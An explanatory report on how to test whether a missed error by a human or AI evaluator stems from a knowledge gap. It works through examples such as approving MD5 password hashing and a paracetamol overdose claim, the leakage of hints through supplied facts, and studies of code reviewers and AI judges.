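# Supplying the missing fact to test whether an evaluator's failure was a knowledge gap

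## Missed errors and the idea of a knowledge gap

A lot of quality control consists of one person checking another's work for errors. Programmers review each other's code before it goes live, pharmacists check prescriptions, and AI companies pay people to rate their systems' answers. AI models now do some of this checking too. An *evaluator* is a person or model that checks a piece of work and says whether it contains an error, and where. A *missed error* is an error in the work that the evaluator did not report.

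When an evaluator misses an error, the obvious explanation is that the evaluator did not know enough. Researchers can test this by supplying the fact that exposes the error and checking whether the evaluator then finds it. They have run versions of this test on programmers, radiologists, raters of AI answers and AI models acting as judges. The way they ran the test heavily affects what a success proves about the original miss.

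Two examples recur throughout. In the first, a code reviewer has to decide whether to approve a function that saves users' passwords. A well-built site runs each password through a hash function, a one-way calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length, and stores that string instead of the password. The function under review uses MD5, a hash from the early 1990s. MD5 is so fast that a thief with a copy of the database can try billions of guesses a second. The thief can also look up common passwords in tables of precomputed hashes. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as using a modern hash such as bcrypt or Argon2, plus a salt, a random value unique to each user that makes the precomputed tables useless. The reviewer approves the MD5 code because it runs and the login works.

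In the second example, a rater gives full marks to a chatbot's answer about treating a fever at home. Nineteen of the answer's twenty claims are right, but the fourteenth recommends that adults take 2 grams of paracetamol every six hours. That comes to 8 grams a day, which is twice the usual maximum of 4 and enough to damage the liver.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score an evaluator, an experimenter has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them. A *hit* is an error that the evaluator reports, and a *miss* is an error that the evaluator does not report. A *false alarm* is a report of an error where there is none. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of errors present, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct items the evaluator looked at.

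The location of the reported error counts, as well as the decision. A reviewer who rejects the password function because of a good variable name has missed the MD5 error and also raised a false alarm, even though "reject" is the right decision.

The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who flags everything never misses an error. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial AI review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them pooled caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the system that caught 71 may be better at finding errors, or it may just raise more objections. The pooled figure is the hardest to judge because pooling combines every system's false positives along with its catches.

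One remedy is a *clean twin*, a copy of the work with only the error corrected. The password function's twin uses bcrypt and a salt, and the fever answer's twin lowers the dose to 1 gram every six hours. An evaluator who objects to the twin as often as to the original has not detected the error.

### Four causes of a miss

The first possible cause is a *knowledge gap*, meaning that the evaluator lacked the fact needed to recognise the error. The reviewer may have learned to program from a tutorial that used MD5 and never heard that it is unsafe. The rater may not know how much paracetamol is too much. Gaps like this occur even among people who are trying hard. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), a usability study of programmers writing password code, participants who set out to store passwords securely often failed because the methods they had learnt were out of date.

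Then there is *unused knowledge*, where the evaluator had the fact but did not bring it to bear on the work. Ask this reviewer whether MD5 is fit for passwords and the answer is an immediate no, but the reviewer was thinking about whether the login worked. The 2017 study has this pattern too: participants whom nobody had told to store passwords securely saved them as plain text. Yardim and colleagues watched a more striking case. A computer science student asked ChatGPT about password validation and got a reply that recommended bcrypt in among the functional suggestions. The student adopted all the suggestions except bcrypt, and later said that in a company they would have stored the password securely. (AI models do something similar. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review vulnerable code that they had written themselves recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases.)

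A third evaluator never examined the passage. With twenty claims to get through, the rater may have read the first six closely and skimmed the rest. Hospital staff also skip checks. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioids safely, 95% of participants drew up the correct volume of the drug, so most could evidently handle a dose, but only 48% carried out the dosage part of the double-check.

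Last, the evaluator can fail to reason from the fact to the error. The rater knows the limit of 4 grams a day and reads "2 grams every six hours", but doesn't multiply by four. The reviewer knows MD5 is weak and sees it in the code, but wrongly decides that the salt makes up for it. A salt defeats precomputed tables but doesn't slow guessing.

These causes overlap. An evaluator who expects no problem with a dose will skim it, and it is hard to say whether the resulting miss comes from unused knowledge or from not examining the passage. It is also unclear what counts as having the fact when the evaluator has a web browser open. One participant in the study by Yardim and colleagues was unfamiliar with salting but still submitted a properly salted solution, copied from ChatGPT. A reviewer who could have looked up MD5 in ten seconds but didn't could be said either to have a knowledge gap or to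 have never asked the question.

### Why the cause matters

People who oversee AI work need a different remedy for each cause. A knowledge gap requires documentation or an expert who already has the knowledge. If evaluators have the knowledge but do not use it, they need an instruction that brings it to mind. If they are not examining every passage, they need more time or smaller tasks. Smaller tasks also help evaluators who fail to connect a fact to its consequence. The wrong remedy can be useless. A rater who does not know the limit for paracetamol will still accept claim fourteen when given more time. A reviewer who already knows that MD5 is unsafe gains at most a reminder from a ten-page guideline saying so.

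In one of the password studies, Yardim and colleagues had 80 freelance developers write registration code and told some of them, "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." This instruction significantly improved the security of the code even though it contained no facts about hashes or salts, so the experimenters did not have to supply that knowledge. The developers may not have known it all already, since they could search the web and use AI assistants once the instruction had prompted them to think about security.

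An instruction or a warning does not help everyone, though. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave developers an assistant rigged to suggest MD5. Of the developers notified about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure. A knowledge gap seems likely in their case.

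Hiring experts, the standard answer to a knowledge gap, also has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Among very experienced readers, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, they fell much further, from 79.7% to 19.8%, so expertise helped. But it is hard to believe that the very experienced readers made these errors because they didn't know what a suspicious mammogram looks like.

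The evidence for smaller tasks is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. They observed that as the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The scoring instrument also differed between rounds, so density may not fully explain the result, though it is what one would expect from a rater facing twenty fluent claims.

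The same choice of remedy comes up when the evaluator is a model. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions, human raters saw the patient's diagnosis and body measurements, while the AI judge saw only a reference answer and the answer to be graded. *IndoNutriQA* attributes part of the judge's shortfall on unsupported content to "an information gap rather than a reasoning gap", and argues that judges should get the patient record. This diagnosis is inferred from the difference in what the raters and the judge saw. Rerunning the judge with the patient record would test it.

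### What a verdict leaves open

Misses are common even among capable people, and the cause is rarely clear from the verdict alone. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI assistant. The task descriptions did not mention security. None of the 14 raised it in their first prompt, and only 2 caught security problems in the result. One immediately noticed that the code took the user's identity from the incoming request, which let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained.

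The other twelve misses could have several causes. Some participants had named the relevant kind of vulnerability in the interview less than an hour earlier, which suggests they had the knowledge but didn't use it. One developer admitted that with AI tools "I would overlook things, not read line by line", so he or she may not have examined the relevant passages. Another was satisfied with the output but said he would not have been in his actual job, so low stakes may have contributed. In the debugging task, uploads from different users shared one temporary file path. A developer could understand this fault and still treat it as an ordinary bug, without concluding that one user's file could end up with another. With 14 people and no follow-up test of what each one knew, the study cannot show how many misses each cause explains.

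A study of long answers comes closer to the fever example. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each expert chose three papers they had written, asked an AI system twelve questions about them, and read its answers while thinking aloud. The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that is now old, and made many mistakes. All ten experts noticed unaided that it had misinterpreted their papers. Only one noticed false citation details, such as wrong author names, dates or journals, and that was by chance, because the expert's own name was wrong.

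The researchers then gave the experts a list of questions about particular kinds of error, without telling them the correct citations. This time eight of the ten found false citation details, according to the study's table of results (the text names only five). The experts were reading about their own papers, so they must have already known most of the names and titles, and a knowledge gap is a poor explanation for most of the misses. It could still explain some of them, since few authors know their page numbers or digital identifiers by heart. It is also unclear whether the experts had first read the references and let them pass or had skipped them. Every expert who used the list was also rereading the answers, and some might have found the errors without it.

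*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) got further by ruling out missing knowledge in advance. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had replaced some of those scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale, and discarded any planted error that took outside subject knowledge to recognise. They then compared how far the experts agreed with the 26 remaining planted scores and with correct ones. Given one planted score and one correct score at random, the experts' ratings would mark the planted one as more doubtful about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts could therefore tell good scores from bad fairly well, but far from perfectly. They had watched every video, and their instructions said that the assistant could be wrong and that they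 should verify its scores and not copy them, so a missing fact is hard to blame for the errors they missed. The other three causes remain possible, as does honest disagreement on a matter like the pacing of a lesson.

### The basic test

The direct way to check for a knowledge gap is to supply the missing knowledge and test the evaluator again. In the *before-and-after* form, the evaluator reviews the work and gives a verdict. The experimenter then provides a *supplied fact*, which is information that exposes the error when combined with the work. For the code reviewer it might be "MD5 is not safe for storing passwords", and for the rater "an adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours". The evaluator then reviews the same work again with this fact. If the evaluator finds an error missed in the first review, this is called *recovered detection*.

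Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 reviewers see the password function and 40 catch the error. The other 60 get the sentence about MD5, and 30 of them now catch the error. The recovery rate is 30 out of 60, or one half.

The other form uses *separate groups*. One group reviews the code alone and another has the fact from the start. If 40% of the first group and 70% of the second catch the error, the fact is worth 30 percentage points. Writing *h*₀ for the hit rate without the fact and *h*₁ for the hit rate with it, the share of misses that the fact prevented is

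(*h*₁ − *h*₀) / (1 − *h*₀) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

which matches the before-and-after result. The formula assumes that the groups are alike, which random assignment takes care of on average, and that the fact never causes anyone to miss an error they would otherwise have caught.

In practice, the two forms can give different results. In the before-and-after form, the experimenter knows which reviewers missed the error and which of them later caught it, but all of them have had a second look, and being asked to look again hints that something is wrong. Some may also defend their first verdict. Using separate groups avoids these problems but cannot show whether a particular reviewer who missed the error would have caught it with the missing fact.

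Both forms need the clean twin, because reviewers who have just read that MD5 is unsafe may grow suspicious of all password code and reject the bcrypt version too. In that case, part of the gain in hits is only a greater readiness to object. In both forms, perhaps one line of the code contains the letters "MD5", so a reviewer given the sentence about MD5 learns where to look as well as what is true. This report calls that side effect a *location leak*.

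## What it shows when a supplied fact restores detection

Recovered detection doesn't by itself prove that a knowledge gap caused the miss. The reviewer missed the MD5 error, then found it after learning that MD5 is unsafe. Concluding that ignorance caused the miss is what doctors call reasoning *ex juvantibus*, which means inferring the cause of an illness from the treatment that relieves it. In *Serotonin and Depression*, Lacasse and Leo (2005) objected to using this reasoning to support the theory that low serotonin causes depression. They pointed out that aspirin cures headaches, but this doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin causes them.

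In emergency medicine, doctors have often taken relief after a dose of nitroglycerin, which widens blood vessels, as a sign that chest pain comes from the heart. *Can chest pain relief by nitroglycerin predict active CAD* describes a study of 459 emergency patients with chest pain (CAD is coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart). The drug relieved the pain of 49 of the 141 patients with active disease, or 35%, and of 113 of the 275 patients without it, or 41%. Among patients with a clear diagnosis, 30% of the 162 who felt relief had the disease, compared with 34% overall, so relief did not help doctors identify the cause. Nitroglycerin also relaxes spasms of the esophagus, and some patients probably felt better because someone was treating them.

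A supplied fact has side effects too.

### Five routes to recovery

A reviewer might approve the password function, then find the error after reading "MD5 is not safe for storing passwords". The sentence could have helped in any of five ways.

- It filled a knowledge gap. The reviewer had never heard that MD5 was unsafe.
- It reminded the reviewer of something known. The reviewer could have said the same thing at any time, but was thinking about the login.
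- It pointed to the passage. "MD5" appears on one line, which the reviewer had skimmed and now read properly.
- It signalled that an error exists. People don't usually bring up unsafe hashes when the code is fine, so the reviewer went through the function again in a more suspicious mood.
- It did the reasoning. The reviewer knew that MD5 was weak but thought the salt made up for it, and the sentence settled the matter.

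Only the reviewer who had never heard that MD5 was unsafe had a knowledge gap. A supplied fact can help in more than one way at once, since a sentence that fills a gap will usually also show the reviewer where to look and suggest that something is wrong.

Tutoring software keeps some of these routes apart, because a good tutor gives away as little as possible. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes a program for teaching database queries that at first tells the student only whether the whole solution is right. If the student submits again, it highlights a wrong step without comment. The first response is a warning and the highlight is a pointer, and neither contains any fact about databases.

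In VanLehn's example from a physics tutor, a student has to draw the acceleration of an elevator that is moving down and slowing. The tutor begins with "Notice that the elevator is slowing down." If that fails, it states the rule that a slowing object accelerates in the direction opposite to its velocity, then applies the rule to the elevator, and finally tells the student to draw the arrow straight up. A student who succeeds after the first hint already knew the rule. If the tutor had started with the rule, the same student would presumably have succeeded too, but would have seemed not to know it. Similarly, an experimenter who supplies the missing fact without first trying a weaker hint can easily conclude that an evaluator lacked a fact it already knew.

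People often miss errors that they know enough to catch. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) put 40 questions to 200 people online, half of them with a wrong name or term. They told participants that some questions were impossible to answer and offered that as a response. Afterwards they asked for each key fact directly. Participants had fallen for 52% of the distorted questions whose key facts they could supply. Giving them the relevant fact beforehand, such as "Noah took the animals onto the ark", would probably have prevented most of these errors, but that would not have shown that they lacked the knowledge.

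Speckmann and Unkelbach also describe older experiments by Erickson and Mattson, in which people who knew the facts answered wrongly 52.3% of the time. The error rate fell to 26.5% when the sentence began with the wrong name and people judged it true or false. Moving a name to the front adds no fact about the Bible, though the change to true-or-false judgements may explain some of the drop.

AI models can also fail to find an error that they are able to fix. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the language models of the time on chains of reasoning that contained a logical mistake. The models were bad at finding the mistake, but did better on the tasks once the researchers told them where it was.

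Sometimes a single word is enough to restore detection. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave 14 models without special training in long reasoning the same error, once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own reply. Their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply, so they had the knowledge to correct many errors that they let stand. Adding "Wait" after the error cut this shortfall by 89.3%. "Wait" contains no arithmetic. It works as a warning, and perhaps also shows where the error is, since it comes directly afterward.

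That result doesn't apply to every missed error. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors when they were presented as a user's. Tsui calls the rest ambiguous because the models may have lacked the knowledge or again failed to use it.

### The inference in numbers

How far recovery should raise one's belief in a knowledge gap depends on how often evaluators *without* a gap recover too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 reviewers miss the MD5 error and that 40 of them have a knowledge gap. The prior probability of a gap is then 0.4. The sentence about MD5 restores detection in 80% of the reviewers with a gap, which makes 32 people. It also restores detection in half of the other 60, which makes 30 people, because it reminds, points, warns or reasons for them. (Some of the 30 would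 have found the error merely by reading the code again.)

Writing *G* for a knowledge gap and *R* for recovery, Bayes' rule gives

P(*G* | *R*) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 32 / 62 ≈ 0.52

When a reviewer recovers after being given the missing fact, the probability that they had a knowledge gap rises only from 0.4 to 0.52, even though the success looks decisive.

Now suppose the experimenter removes the leakage, so that only 10% of the reviewers without a gap recover. The calculation becomes

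P(*G* | *R*) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 32 / 38 ≈ 0.84

The reviewers with a gap behave as before, so all of the improvement comes from the people who never needed the fact. How informative a recovery is depends on the ratio of the two recovery rates, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.6 in the leaky version and 8 in the clean one. For nitroglycerin it was about 0.85, which was not distinguishable in that study from 1, the value at which a result gives no information.

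The fall from 50% to 10% is optimistic, though, because a fact can still remind reviewers of what they already know even if it doesn't reveal where the error is. Suppose 30 of the 60 reviewers without a gap had unused knowledge, and 18 of them recovered because the sentence reminded them of MD5's weakness. If the experimenter eliminates every other route but these 18 still recover, the probability of a gap after recovery is 32 / (32 + 18), or 0.64. To reach 0.84, the experimenter also needs a way to distinguish reviewers who were reminded of the fact from those who learned it, such as asking them beforehand what they know.

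Removing the leak can also lower the recovery rate of reviewers with a gap, because some of them needed the pointer as well as the fact. If their rate falls from 80% to 60% while the others' rate falls to 10%, the result is 0.80, which is still much better than 0.52.

Each of these rates has to be estimated. Control groups that get a warning or a pointer but not the fact can provide an estimate of the 50%. Without it, we can infer very little from a recovery rate alone.

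### When the fact does not help

Suppose the reviewer reads the sentence about MD5 and still approves the function. In the leaky version, 8 of the 40 reviewers with a gap fail to recover, and so do 30 of the other 60. The probability of a gap drops to 8 / 38, or 0.21. In the clean version it drops to 8 / 62, or 0.13. Failing to recover is therefore evidence against a knowledge gap, but does not rule one out.

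These figures assume that people who lack a fact can usually apply it once they get it. If the fact is hard to apply, and only 40% of the reviewers with a gap recover, then a reviewer's continued failure is much weaker evidence against a knowledge gap.

| Version of the test | Recovery with a gap | Recovery without a gap | Probability of a gap after recovery | Probability of a gap after no recovery |
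|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky fact | 80% | 50% | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Leak removed | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Leak removed, fact hard to use | 40% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.31 |

With a prior of 0.4, a drop to 0.31 is hardly a refutation.

An evaluator may fail because it does not understand the supplied fact. "MD5 lacks a work factor" is true and exposes the error, but it does not help a reviewer who has never heard of a work factor (a setting that makes each guess slower). The evaluator may also be missing more than one fact. If the function calls a library routine that uses MD5 by default, the reviewer also has to know about that default.

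The evaluator may also not believe the supplied fact. A rater who has taken 8 grams of paracetamol a day without noticing any harm may trust that experience over a sentence from an experimenter. Some developers in the password studies kept MD5 even after a notification because they believed it was secure.

AI judges can easily be made to disbelieve a fact they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers by comparing them with a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one that contradicted what the model believed. The judge was still supposed to mark an answer correct if it agreed with the reference. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges did particularly badly on answers that matched the new reference, often marking them wrong.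 When the replacement agreed with the judge's belief, accuracy barely changed, so the judges could evidently follow the instructions.

The problem was much smaller in some models. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B, an open model, dropped by 49 points, but the version that reasons at length before answering dropped by 14. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may not escape this bias and cites GPT-5.2, but its evidence on GPT-5.2 is not a direct test of grading, so the small drop that Lee and colleagues measured in GPT-5 probably deserves more weight. The judges in these experiments were right to doubt that the references were true. An evaluator with a mistaken belief faces the same conflict when given a true fact, and may reject it just as firmly.

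The remaining possibility is that the evaluator understands and believes the fact but does not apply it. In a classic set of experiments, the psychologists Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. According to a summary by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people found the solution without the story and about 30% with it. Roughly another 50% found it after a hint to use the story.

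Novick and Holyoak (1991) reason that if people do better with the hint than without it, they had trouble retrieving what they had read. This is a cleaner test of unused knowledge than the usual one because the experimenters supplied the knowledge themselves. It also shows how a failure to recover can mislead, since someone who stopped after the story would have seen most participants fail and might have concluded that they were missing something else. Solving a puzzle by analogy is harder, though, than comparing a dose with a limit.

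In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions to school word problems. GPT-4o found it 54.5% of the time when given only the problem and the student's work, and 63.6% of the time when also given a full correct solution. On a set of harder problems, adding the correct solution raised its accuracy from 39.3% to 43.7%. Even with the correct solution, GPT-4o failed to locate more than a third of the errors in the easier set and more than half in the harder one.

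Across models, solving the problem correctly was also only weakly related to finding the student's mistake. One model trained specifically for mathematics did worse when given the correct solution, falling from 45.0% to 30.4% on the word problems. The formula for separate groups assumes that supplying the fact never causes a miss, and results like this violate that assumption.

### Measuring the location leak

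We can measure how much a fact reveals about where the error is in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely places. The fever answer has twenty claims, so a rater who knows only that exactly one is wrong faces log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits of uncertainty.

Now the experimenter supplies only the limit for paracetamol. Claim fourteen is the only claim that gives a dose of paracetamol, so if the rater assumes that the fact is relevant to the error, only one candidate is left. The rater then has all 4.3 bits of information about the error's location. Highlighting claim fourteen would provide the same amount of information without teaching the rater anything about paracetamol.

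The experimenter can instead put the limit among nine decoy facts, each of them true and each concerning a different correct claim. One might give the temperature that counts as a fever, and another how much water to drink. The rater now has ten claims to consider. The remaining uncertainty is log₂(10), about 3.3 bits, so the ten facts together give away

log₂(20) − log₂(10) = 1 bit

The supplied facts reveal which half of the answer the rater should check. Including nineteen decoy facts, one for each of the other claims, removes this hint.

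This holds only if the ten facts look equally relevant. In general, the leak is log₂(*q* / *p*), where *p* is the probability that the rater puts on the faulty claim before seeing the facts, and *q* is the probability after seeing them but before comparing any with the answer. With ten evenly matched facts, *p* is 1/20 and *q* is 1/10, which again gives 1 bit. But if the limit for paracetamol is the only one of the ten that sounds like a safety notice, the rater may give claim fourteen a probability of 1/2. The leak is then log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, and the nine decoys have removed only 1 of the original 4.3 bits.

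The measure covers an error's location and leaves out the warning that an error exists, so the example assumes the rater already knows there is one. It also describes what a rater could infer from the facts, though an inattentive rater may infer nothing. Two leaks of 3 bits could affect raters quite differently if one is easier to notice. The measure is best for comparing versions of a test before running it.

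### How facts give errors away

The most basic leak occurs when the experimenter chooses the fact because of the error. There are thousands of true statements about fever, so supplying the one about the maximum dose suggests to the rater that the dose matters. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, analyse a related effect in choices between differently worded options. "90% survive" and "10% die" are logically equivalent, but a listener can still learn something from which one the speaker chooses. They call descriptions *information equivalent* only if the listener can draw no inference relevant to the choice from the speaker's wording.

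Research on automated fact-checking has the same problem on a large scale. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined datasets in which a program gets a claim and some evidence and must decide whether the claim is true. In several of them, the evidence came from articles by professional fact-checkers or from pages repeating their findings. Such evidence exists only because somebody has already judged the claim. Glockner and colleagues found that programs trained on one large dataset relied on this leaked evidence, so their scores are a poor guide to how they would handle a new claim. They argue that the evidence should be sufficient to refute the claim and should not leak from existing fact-checks. No dataset of real-world misinformation that they surveyed met both requirements.

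Shared wording, like the letters "MD5" in both the fact and the code, is easier to spot. The experimenter could remove this leak by writing "fast general-purpose hashes are unsafe for passwords" instead, but the reviewer would then have to know that MD5 is a fast general-purpose hash. Some reviewers with a real knowledge gap won't know that and will still fail.

The phrasing of a supplied fact can make it sound like a correction. "An adult should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours" suggests that somebody has exceeded 4 grams. "Adults usually take up to 1 gram at a time, at most four times a day" exposes the same error but sounds more like a leaflet. Words such as "actually", "never" and "contrary to common belief" are worse, because they strongly imply that the work says the opposite.

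The placement of a supplied fact can also reveal where the error is, as when a note sits in the margin beside claim fourteen. So can the way an experimenter lays out the information. Srivatsa and colleagues had each model rewrite the correct solution to follow the student's steps, changing only what was needed to make them correct. The model then looked for the error using this rewrite instead of the original solution. The rewrite drew only on the problem, the student's work and the correct solution. Yet on the word problems, Llama3-70B went from 49.5% with the original solution to 61.3% with the rewrite. GPT-4o gained only a point there, but nearly six on the harder set. When the two solutions are parallel, finding the error is close to finding the first line that differs. Some of the gain may also come from the model's reasoning while rewriting, so a location leak may not explain all of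 it.

Finally, supplying the fact after the verdict suggests to the evaluator that the verdict may be wrong, as any request for a second look does. Including the same fact in a general briefing at the start gives less of a hint that something is wrong, though the choice of topic still hints at what to look for. The same difference arises in studies where radiologists get a patient's history before or after reading an image.

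### Missing facts and missing documents

So far the supplied fact has been about the world. MD5 is unsafe for passwords in every company, and a reviewer could have learned that from a textbook. Other errors exist only relative to a document. Suppose the project's specification requires the site to log users out after 15 minutes, and the code logs them out after 30. The reviewer couldn't know from security training alone that 30 is wrong, because it might be right in another project.

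If the reviewer never had the specification, the knowledge gap is already established before the test, so recovery is not further evidence for it. The test can still show whether the specification is enough for the reviewer to find the error. The remedy is also different, since attaching the specification to each review might help, but training or hiring better reviewers will not. The nutrition benchmark described earlier is an example of this case, because the AI judge was not given the patient's record. Even a judge with extensive knowledge of nutrition could not have determined the patient's weight without it.

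The evaluator also has to know that the work should follow the document. Glockner and colleagues give the example of a false claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank accounts in 2022. The claim was based on tax legislation, and fact-checkers refuted it by showing that the legislation did not support it. But the legislation does not explicitly rule out spying, so it is useless as evidence to someone who doesn't know that the claim came from it. Glockner and colleagues analysed 75 false claims and found that fact-checkers refuted 49 by relying on a link between the claim and its source, and only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim.

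An experimenter who supplies a document is therefore often supplying both its contents and the statement that the work must agree with it. If the evaluator gets only the contents and still fails, the evaluator may have taken the document for background reading. If the document conflicts with what the evaluator believes about the world, knowing more can make the evaluator worse at the task, as it did for the AI judges with swapped references.

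Documents have the advantage of containing their own decoys. A specification with forty rules covering every part of the code reveals very little about which part is wrong. If the experimenter copies out only the rule about logging out, that rule leaks as much as any other lone fact.

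## Programmers who were warned, given a checklist or shown the faulty line

Supplying a fact can help an evaluator find an error it missed by teaching it something new, but also by reminding it of something it knew, warning it that there is an error, or pointing to where the error is. Researchers who study programmers have tested some of these kinds of help separately. They have told reviewers that a piece of code contains a security flaw without saying what it is, given them lists of things to check, and shown people the faulty line without explanation. None of this help includes the fact that exposes the error, so a programmer who then finds the error probably already knew that fact or knew enough to look it up.

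### A warning without the fact

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) ran a before-and-after test online with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java code that managed employees' vacations and contained one of two security flaws.

Eighty participants got code with a *SQL injection* vulnerability. The program looks up an employee by pasting the ID straight into a database command, so someone can change what the command does by entering database code instead of an ID. The other 66 got code that accepts a quantity without checking its range, so a user can benefit by entering a negative number. Presumably an employee who books minus five days of vacation gains five days. Checking the input before using it prevents both flaws, but only SQL injection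 is a famous attack, with textbook coverage and a well-known webcomic about it.

The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers introduced it as a study on improving code review and did not mention security.
2. Participants reviewed the code.
3. The next page revealed that the study was about security, defined a software vulnerability, and asked participants about their security knowledge and habits.
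4. The researchers warned participants that the code they had just reviewed contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where.
5. Participants reviewed the code again, unless they thought they had already found the vulnerability.
6. The researchers revealed the flaw and asked participants why they had found or missed it.

In the first review, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 found the unchecked quantity. After the warning, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked quantity.

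The 13 late finders of the SQL injection are good evidence against a knowledge gap, because the warning did not explain SQL injection. Unless they looked it up between the two reviews, they already knew what it was when they missed it. So at least 46% of these misses had some other cause. When the researchers asked for reasons, the late finders usually said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

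A few programmers said they had noticed the problem the first time but weren't confident enough to report it. The warning did give them useful information, since it confirmed their suspicion, but it could just as easily have confirmed a mistaken one. Nobody reviewed a version of the code without the flaw, so we don't know how many warned programmers would have reported a flaw that wasn't there.

The difference between the two flaws is harder to interpret. Both groups got the same warning and the same second look, yet 46% of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection then found it, compared with 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity. The 28 who had missed the SQL injection were, if anything, the weaker reviewers, since most of their group had already found it, so the difference must come from the flaws themselves. Braz and colleagues point to the visibility of the attack.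 The code with the SQL injection shows a textbook pattern, whereas reviewers of the unchecked quantity had to think of an attack themselves. It is hard to say what fact these reviewers were missing, since every programmer knows that a number can be negative. They may instead have failed to reason from that fact to the error, either because they weren't in the habit of asking what a dishonest user would enter or because they didn't see how a negative number could lead to a free vacation.

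### The 60 who still missed it

After the warning, 15 people had still not found the SQL injection and 45 had not found the unchecked quantity. They may have lacked the knowledge to do so. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation participants gave for missing the SQL injection, with seven mentions, and one wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability."

For the unchecked quantity, though, a lack of knowledge or experience was the least common of the four main reasons. Six answers mentioned it, while ten mentioned a lack of attention and nine a focus on other aspects of the code. The remaining eight came from people who had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check whether participants were making an effort. Some of these people may never have looked again, since the second review was optional for anyone who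 thought they had already found the flaw.

A warning also leaves reviewers with 140 lines to search, so someone can know what SQL injection is and still not read the right line closely. To find out whether these 60 people lacked the knowledge, the researchers could have given them only the missing fact, for example that a program should reject negative quantities, and let them try a third time. Instead, they revealed the type and location of the flaw together, which ended the test.

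The study also had no group that reviewed the code twice without a warning, so we can't tell how many of the 20 people who found the flaw on the second review needed the warning. The paper's significance test doesn't settle this. It compares the number of people who went from missing the flaw to finding it with the number who went from finding it to missing it, but only people who had missed the flaw did the second review, so the second number had to be zero. Six recoveries would have been enough for a significant result, even if all six people had only needed to read the code again.

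This omission matters little for the question of knowledge gaps, because someone who spots a SQL injection on a second reading also knew what it was the first time. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because a reminder about security takes much less effort than a second full review. The warning also came after a page that announced the topic, defined a vulnerability and asked about security habits, any of which could have reminded a reviewer about security.

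### An instruction compared with two checklists

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of the second look by using separate groups. They had 150 people review 160 lines of Java that register new users on a website. One of the two planted flaws was the familiar use of MD5 for passwords. The other was that when a database command fails, the program writes the whole command, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, to a log file.

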